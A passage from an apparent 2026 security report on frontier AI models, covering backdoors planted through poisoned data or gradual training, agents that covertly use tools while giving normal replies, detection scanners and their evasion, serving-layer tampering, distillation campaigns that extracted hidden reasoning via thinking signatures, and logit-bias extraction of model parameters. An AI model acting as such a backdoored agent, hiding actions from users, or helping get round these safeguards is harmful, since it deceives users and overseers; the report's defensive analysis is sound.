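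A backdoor may be harder to remove if it is added gradually rather than all at once. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained by several participants, one of them malicious. When that participant added the backdoor gradually, it worked up to 94 percent of the time, and still more than 60 percent of the time after further safety training. When the participant added it all at once, safety training erased it. Closed developers rarely share training with strangers, but an insider could also add a backdoor gradually, and a reviewer who looks at one change at a time might not notice.

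### Why an early change reaches everyone

A developer makes one final set of weights and copies it to every server. If those weights contain a backdoor, every copy does too, even if the service runs 10,000 of them. The developer's systems will sign and distribute the altered file because it is now the official version.

Several products may also share the same weights, as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 do, so a backdoor in one would be in the other. The developer's staff would also be using the backdoored model. A backdoored internal coding agent might insert flaws into the software used to train the next model. However, Hu and colleagues tested only fixed commands and leave subtler sabotage of code as an open question.

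A backdoor with a rare trigger can still cause widespread damage. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one request in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day would set off the backdoor about 1,000 times daily. A tester who sent 100,000 ordinary prompts before release would have less than a 10 percent chance of setting it off.

Some triggers can't turn up in realistic tests before release. *SilentCall* (2026) recounts that Price and colleagues built backdoors in 2024 that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Testers can invent future headlines, but they can't know which real ones the attacker has in mind. *SilentCall* itself deals with agents that secretly use a tool when the trigger appears but give the user the usual reply, so a tester who reads only the replies would see nothing wrong.

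### Tampering after release

The finished weights should stay the same after release, so later attacks mostly change the system around them or alter somebody's private copy. The serving layer is the software that loads the weights, adds the system prompt and runs the filters. An attacker who controls it could turn off a filter, add instructions to every request or load a different model. The first two change the system rather than the model, but customers would experience them as a change in the model.

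Hurel and colleagues rate serving-layer tampering as a medium risk, below direct changes to the weights, but say that access to this infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. One compromised server out of 10,000 would handle about 0.01 percent of requests if traffic were spread evenly. But an attacker who got into the system that sends settings to all the servers could affect every customer within minutes. A tampered model update, which is effectively a new release, could do the same. After release, the separation between servers and between customers limits the damage, but an attacker with the right access can get around it.

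If the developer sells fine-tuning, customers can change a model, but each gets a private version and other customers continue to use the original. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, to add a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. As in their other experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they added far more clean ones.

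Sometimes the customer is the attacker and wants a model that no longer refuses requests. This resembles a jailbreak that doesn't have to be repeated, and it changes only the customer's own version. In other cases the customer is the victim, because somebody has poisoned the examples it collected. If a bank fine-tunes its website's model on poisoned examples, every user of the website, possibly millions of people, gets the altered version. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training when the customer doesn't intend it, according to a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues that Souly and colleagues cite.

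A customer's fine-tuning can activate harmful behaviour planted in the model earlier. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. The original model would look normal in all the developer's tests, and the harmful behaviour would appear only in customers' fine-tuned versions.

### Searching for an unknown backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it, so recent detection methods look inside the model. Microsoft released a scanner that does this in February 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that it works because a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that poisoned it. The scanner feeds the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with text resembling its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, then looks for recurring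 fragments.

The scanner then tries those fragments as triggers and checks how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model processes the trigger's tokens largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and that output differs sharply from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

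According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have a 5 or 6 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

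The scanner needs the model's weights (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026), so a customer can't use it on a closed model through an API. The developer can use it, and an outside evaluator with white-box access could too. Microsoft recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something related to it. In one test, the backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Hogwarts also stood out.

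Their method ranks 518 groups of test prompts by how suspicious they look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.91 for one of the Llama 2 models with a secret suffix, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. When they tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised poisoned training data, which suggests developers should use more than one method.

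Someone who finds a trigger may still not know how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features didn't always change the behaviour. Suppressing other features did stop it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that adversarial training on a model's internal activations removed backdoors better, and didn't require knowing the trigger. The failures in *Sleeper Agents* therefore don't mean that removal is impossible.

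### From small models to frontier models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned in pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that Microsoft scanned had 14 billion. Hu and colleagues, whose largest model had 4 billion, say that frontier models are orders of magnitude bigger. They expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at that scale because it grew with size in their tests. But three sizes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters are weak evidence for that prediction. Developers also now often add a stage with better data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody has shown whether the backdoor Hu and colleagues tested would survive it.

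The experiments show that a backdoor can enter through public text, survive some kinds of clean training and go undetected by ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. A frontier developer could therefore have a backdoored model with excellent test results. We can't infer from these experiments how likely that is, or how many poisoned documents it would take.

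The researchers usually chose simple backdoors with a clear trigger and a recognisable response, because those are easy to measure. This may make their attack results too pessimistic and their detection results too optimistic. A capable state could choose a vague trigger and a response that looks like an honest mistake. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their detection method and tried to evade it, and found that hiding the signal also weakened the backdoor. But the test used small models, and the method assumes that the defender has a clean model for comparison. A frontier developer might have to use its own previous model, which could contain the same poison.

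### Controls on data, checkpoints and updates

Hurel and colleagues list controls for theft, jailbreaks and the other risks in their taxonomy, but give no separate list for manipulation. Developers can borrow most of what they need from ordinary software security, whose basic idea is to know what went into a product and who changed it.

For training data, this means keeping provenance records that show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and how it was filtered. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and checking whether suspicious text has appeared since an earlier crawl. Filters alone are hard to rely on. If an attacker got 25,000 poisoned documents into the raw data and 250 were enough to compromise the model, a filter would have to remove more than 99 percent of them. If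 the filter fails, the developer can still use provenance records to find out which models trained on a bad source.

Signing a checkpoint helps protect the model from tampering at later stages. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a protected key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a server can refuse to load an altered file. But the signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before the developer signed. Each checkpoint's record should therefore also identify the earlier checkpoint, the data and the version of the training code that produced it.

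The code needs protection because a small edit can do great harm. For example, reversing a preference label might take one line. Anthropic already requires signatures on changes to code that touches the weights. This would help, provided the reviewer understands the training code well enough to see what the edit does. The same review should cover changes to data files and scoring rules, which can alter the model just as much.

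Few of the many people who need to read checkpoints also need to overwrite them. A developer can let researchers save experimental versions to a separate place and require a second person's approval before one becomes the official model. It should record every write in a log that the person making the change can't edit. If outside evaluators need to modify a model, they can work on a disposable copy that never returns to the release process.

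Before release, the developer should test exactly the files and settings that customers will get. Safety results for one checkpoint are weak evidence about a later one that has been retrained, compressed to run faster or connected to different filters. Comparing fingerprints shows whether the weights on the servers are the ones that were tested, and checking the system prompt and filters in the same way covers some of the serving layer. The developer should also scan for backdoors at this point, while it can still delay the launch.

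A fine-tuning service can screen customers' examples before training and test each new version before releasing it. It should also keep the input and output filters outside the fine-tuned model, so that training can't remove them. The tests may still miss harmful behaviour that a customer has hidden behind a trigger, for the same reason that the developer's own tests miss a backdoor. Keeping each customer's version separate is more dependable, because it limits the damage even when screening fails.

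Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence for agents is to check their actions. Whatever the trigger, a compromised agent eventually has to run a harmful command. The system can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it few permissions and ask a person to confirm risky actions. These measures also work against prompt injection, so a developer doesn't have to know which kind of attack it faces.

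If tampering succeeds, the developer needs an earlier version to restore. Restoring a system prompt or reloading the correct weights can take minutes. A backdoor from pretraining is much harder to undo, because the poisoned documents may be spread throughout the data and every late checkpoint may contain their effects. Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain from scratch. The developer can at least withdraw a bad model from all the servers it controls, but an air-gapped copy in a customer's building will stay in use until someone there installs the replacement.

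## What can be copied from a model through its outputs?

A customer who can't read or change a model's weights can still copy much of what the model does by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but people can also use distillation to copy somebody else's model without permission.

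Attackers can also use a model's outputs for model extraction, which means calculating some of the model's actual parameters or the size of its layers. So far, extraction has recovered only a small part of any commercial language model, whereas distillation can produce a working competing model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a company wants its own model, the student, to fix software bugs as well as Claude does. It sends Claude perhaps 100,000 bug reports from public software projects and saves each reply, along with any reasoning Claude shows. Then it runs each project's tests and throws away the fixes that fail. It uses the remaining examples for supervised fine-tuning, which means adjusting the student's weights until the student gives a high probability to each token Claude wrote.

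A company can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The teacher can be the grader, or it can write tens of thousands of new tasks. The student then learns mostly from its own attempts, so its training data may contain little text by the teacher.

Either way, the student must already be a fairly capable model, and the copier needs chips to train it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and on the copier's computing power.

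Copiers especially want the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little about solving other problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes an Anthropic evaluation of students trained on output from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on only summaries of the reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage when it trained students on coding and defensive security work. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a copy worse, but a student can still do well without it.

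Skills can also spread beyond the topics in the collected answers, because a model that reasons better in general is better at most tasks, including harmful ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes company research in which distillation moved a student model closer to dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

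The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, architecture or training recipe. It doesn't get the filters either, because they run on the original developer's servers, and it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its own developer trains it to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the copies don't match the full capabilities of the American originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

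### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies that steer away from censored topics | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
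| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It had also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. One of DeepSeek's techniques was to give Claude a finished answer and ask it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, which produced step-by-step training data in bulk.

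Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. These services run what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", large networks of fake accounts spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

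A single request from such a campaign can look innocent. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request any office worker might make. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

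None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Two researchers were sceptical. Erik Cambria, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry, since American companies use distillation too. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic might have timed its accusations to build a case for keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Anthropic does argue in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

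*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes considerable online mockery of Anthropic. In 2025, the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement makes Anthropic an awkward victim, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

The volumes were also smaller than "16 million exchanges" suggests. If an average exchange produced 3,000 tokens at $10 per million, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 450 million tokens, worth $4,500, and all three campaigns together would come to 48 billion tokens, worth $480,000. Frontier developers pretrain on trillions of tokens. On these assumptions, DeepSeek's exchanges look more like a research project than the foundation of a company's models.

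But a company doesn't need as much data as pretraining takes to teach a finished model new skills. Anthropic's own research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it reported in September involved. The smallest total it gave for those campaigns was 400,000 exchanges, so the finding supports its concern about Moonshot and MiniMax better than its concern about the DeepSeek campaign it reported in February.

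### Larger campaigns later in the year

Other developers had similar complaints. In a 12 February memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models by new, disguised methods. TechInformed also reports that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two American senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports a total of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had a much higher count for Alibaba. Since its first disclosure, it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given totals for five of them.

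| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Added a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers who used coding tools |
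| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up reasoning already taken from it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. Moonshot's total is larger, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. DeepSeek's daily average in that fortnight was more than five times its total in the campaign Anthropic had reported in February.

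Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Some entered passwords, internal company code or surveillance footage, all of which went to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told the customers that it was forwarding their requests.

The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied on resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax's aim was to collect users' exchanges with those models.

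On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of their development strategy. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from other companies' models.

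Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI lets anyone download its weights.

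The main accusation agrees with what several companies have reported, and these mistakes don't refute it. But they make the advisory weak evidence for its strongest claim, that the Chinese companies depend on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. Measuring this would require comparing student models trained with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

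OpenAI reported another campaign on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* traces it back to the first week of July. The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated conversations so that the models reproduced this reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

### Why copying starts on the first day of sale

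Before release, only staff, internal software and perhaps a few evaluators can query the model, and the developer knows who they are. A company that wanted millions of answers would have to recruit someone with access, and that many unusual questions from one person would be easy to notice.

That protection disappears within hours of the model going on sale. MiniMax already had accounts, prompts and a training process, so it only had to change the model name in its requests. A developer that watches the first month's traffic before building its defences gives copiers a month to collect answers.

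Anthropic's experience with its restricted models supports this. By September, it had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although copiers presumably wanted to copy them. But Anthropic sells Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, and the American agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5's filters can withhold dangerous answers, but customers pay for its general reasoning ability, and a student model can learn that from its answers to harmless questions.

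There is some risk even before release, because the developer's records of internal use are a ready-made training set for anyone who steals them. A million exchanges of 3,000 tokens each would take up about 6.6 gigabytes, which a thief could extract in three days under an egress limit of 2.2 gigabytes a day. A developer should therefore protect its internal transcripts much as it protects its training methods.

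Distillation is also hard to reverse. The developer can ban an account or withdraw the model, which stops the copier from getting new answers, but the copier keeps those it has already collected.

### Calculating part of the hidden model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used outputs to recover parameters from commercial models. Their attack exploits how a language model chooses its next word. The model condenses the text it has read so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer then turns that list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one of the open LLaMA models, for example, the hidden state has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

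A toy model with a vocabulary of five words and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, shows why this leaks information. Its last layer scores "cat" as *a*, "dog" as *b*, "runs" as *a* + *b*, "sleeps" as 2*a* + *b* and "the" as *a* − *b*. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | cat | dog | runs | sleeps | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
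| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row of scores is exactly twice the second row minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because all the scores come from two hidden numbers. The attacker can therefore conclude that the hidden state has two dimensions. If the five scores could vary independently, a third prompt would almost certainly give a row that the first two couldn't produce.

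The scores form a matrix **Q** = **W** · **H**, where **W** is the last layer and **H** contains the hidden states. The rank of **Q**, meaning the number of rows or columns that aren't combinations of others, can't exceed the width of the hidden state. An attacker keeps sending random prompts until the rank stops rising. With the open model Pythia-1.4B, the rank stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width.

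Because computers round the scores, no row is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores, and looked for the point where they drop sharply to the level of rounding errors. For five of the six open models they tested, the resulting width was within one of the correct value. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

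The same calculation recovers the last layer itself, except that the attacker can't tell which internal coordinates the model uses. In the toy example, doubling every hidden number and halving every weight would leave the scores unchanged.

Commercial APIs didn't reveal all the scores, but some gave log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. These APIs also let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. An attacker could use the bonus to push an unlikely token into the visible list, read its log-probability, and subtract the effect of the bonus. By repeating this for every token in the vocabulary, the attacker could reconstruct the full list of scores for a prompt.

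For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which showed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and the researchers estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI permitted the extraction and confirmed that it worked, and the researchers then deleted the data.

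Google and OpenAI later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense is to stop customers from combining the bonus with log-probabilities. Withholding only the log-probabilities is weaker, because an attacker can still work out a token's score from how large a bonus it needs before the model outputs it, though this takes many more requests. The restrictions also affect honest customers, who use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is or to sort documents by relevance.

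The last layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run one. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the total. The layer's width gives a clue to the model's overall size, and knowing the layer might help with other attacks, but older methods for extracting deeper layers don't scale to large language models. The companies in the 2026 campaigns had much more to gain by collecting models' reasoning.

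### Accounts, borders and stolen keys

Developers first defend their models by restricting who can buy access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters exploited most. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who fail. Proxy services use false identities and stolen payment cards to get past ordinary sign-up checks.

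Blocking a region is even easier to get around, because the proxy's computers are outside it. Most of the 5,380 accounts Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Anthropic's block also shuts out ordinary Chinese customers, and some of them use the same proxy services, which makes the distillers' requests harder to pick out.

Rate limits cap how much each account can use, so they do little against thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges reported in February come to fewer than 700 per account over the entire campaigns. Moonshot's forwarding needed only about six requests per account per day. Even at Alibaba's peak, when more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, each account averaged about 860. A programmer with a busy coding agent might send hundreds a day, so a limit strict enough to stop the distillers would annoy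 many paying customers.

Identity checks also fail when the copier uses a real customer's account. An API key is a secret string that the developer uses to identify which customer to bill, and anyone who has it can send requests in that customer's name. Anthropic says proxy services often use keys stolen from legitimate companies and people. The developer may then bill the customer for the copier's requests, and possibly ban the customer's account.

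Criminals also steal keys for other reasons. Anthropic's September report describes hackers with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. In other break-ins, members of the group took a company's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

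A customer can limit the damage from key theft by keeping API keys out of apps, setting a spending limit and replacing keys regularly. A developer can flag a key that is suddenly used for different work from a different country. The developer's internal password rules don't prevent this theft, because the keys are stored in software outside the company.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI now show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. But the model sometimes needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and people copying models have exploited this.

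Claude's API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that the customer's software sends back with the next message. The API uses it to look up the full reasoning and gives that to Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved signatures, pasted them into new conversations and asked Claude to write out the reasoning. Another company told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages.

Anthropic's answer is preserved thinking, a feature that stops customers from changing the instructions or messages before a piece of reasoning. According to 许, it applies to API accounts created after 31 August 2026 that use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models also can't read reasoning from newer ones, so a copier can't use an old model with weak defences to extract it.

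OpenAI has similar defenses. O'Shei explains that its API drops the hidden reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, and that classifiers check whether the model is leaking reasoning through the commands it sends to other software. In OpenAI's internal tests, which used six attacking models, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that the success rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

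Average attack success rates can make a defence look better than it is, because an attacker can test many techniques and then use only the ones that work. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different method of extracting its reasoning. The vast majority failed, so the company used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. A developer has to notice the testing and fix those weaknesses before the larger campaign begins.

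Hiding a model's reasoning also affects honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when an AI agent works on its own. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a customer who sees only a summary may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something. Preserved thinking has also forced some programmers to update their software.

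### Finding the campaigns

Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. Distillation attempts may also be rare, so a large share of the blocked requests could be honest. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt, and the classifier catches 95 percent of attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 attempts and about 1,000 honest requests. That may be acceptable if customers can rephrase their questions, but not if the developer bans people after one flag.

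Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that these classifiers block, to make repeated attempts more expensive. The charge probably won't deter a large company. Even if each of the 12,000 test requests had used 3,000 tokens, the experiment would have cost $360 at the price assumed earlier. The charge matters more to honest customers whose requests are blocked, because they pay without getting an answer.

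To catch a whole campaign, a developer has to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching prompts or synchronized requests. Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. OpenAI bans several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But when Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

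Sharing evidence between companies helps because the copiers share suppliers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that exposed one customer of a proxy network might expose the others. Sharing also matters because copiers move to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cyber abilities and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A developer that still sells old models therefore has to update the safeguards on those too.

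Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic calls the evidence early. A 90 percent cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies' total in February. The estimate also can't include copying that Anthropic hasn't detected.

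The defences have cost Anthropic meaningful revenue, because distillers were paying for trillions of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $10 million. A developer that doesn't act against distillers keeps that money, and 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged this incentive.

Distillation from transcripts bought from resellers is the hardest kind to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The prompts may come from a programmer doing ordinary work, so the traffic contains no sign of distillation. Anthropic can ban the resellers it finds, but otherwise it depends on having kept the model's full reasoning out of the transcripts.

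### Watermarks and spoiled answers

A developer can also watermark the answers by using a secret key to make the model slightly favour certain words. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can test a long text for the pattern. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may favour the same words, which would give the developer evidence of copying even if the transcripts came through a reseller. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, though, and a copier can weaken it by having another model paraphrase the answers.

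The American agencies recommend a more aggressive step, subtly altering responses when a developer suspects distillation to make them less useful for training. They also warn that the Chinese companies have systems for checking the quality of what they collect. For example, a copier that runs tests on every bug fix will throw away the fixes that the developer has deliberately broken. Mistakes in essays or advice are harder to filter out.

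This control could seriously harm an honest customer, who may act on a subtly worse answer without knowing anything is wrong. When a classifier blocks a request, the customer notices and can complain. Summarising the reasoning is much safer, because the final answer stays correct for everyone.

### What governments have done

American law gives developers little help against distillation. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright requires a human author, so a developer probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers. The developer can still rely on its terms of service, but these are hard to enforce against a foreign company that used false names.

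On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026), but it committed the government to sharing intelligence about the campaigns with American developers (The Next Web). This could help developers identify who is responsible, since an intelligence service may know who is behind a shell company when an AI company can see only the customer's payment card.

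The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Sanctions might deter a company like Alibaba, which does business around the world, but they would have less effect on a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

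China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory the day after it came out. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right about the technique, but it doesn't address the fake accounts, the stolen keys or the customers whose conversations went to Claude without their knowledge.

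## What must outside evaluators see, and how can their access be made safe?

Some defences against copying also hinder people with good reasons to examine a model closely. A third-party evaluator may need to read the reasoning that developers now hide, and may have to send far more requests than an ordinary customer. Developers can exempt evaluators from these defences, but a thief who took over an evaluator's account would get the same exemptions.

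### What evaluators test before and after release

Hurel and colleagues describe four common types of test. Dangerous capability tests assess whether a model could, for example, automate a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Propensity tests check for unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get past a model's filters and safety training. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

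Evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments test models too, including the UK, whose AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

If an evaluator finds a problem before release, the developer can still delay the launch, retrain the model or add a filter. But evaluators often test a checkpoint that the developer is still working on. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer describe the product.

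After release, evaluators can test the released product and check whether its safeguards hold up against new jailbreaks. Without special access, though, filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and rate limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. Customers also already have access to any dangerous capability the evaluators find.

### What querying alone can miss

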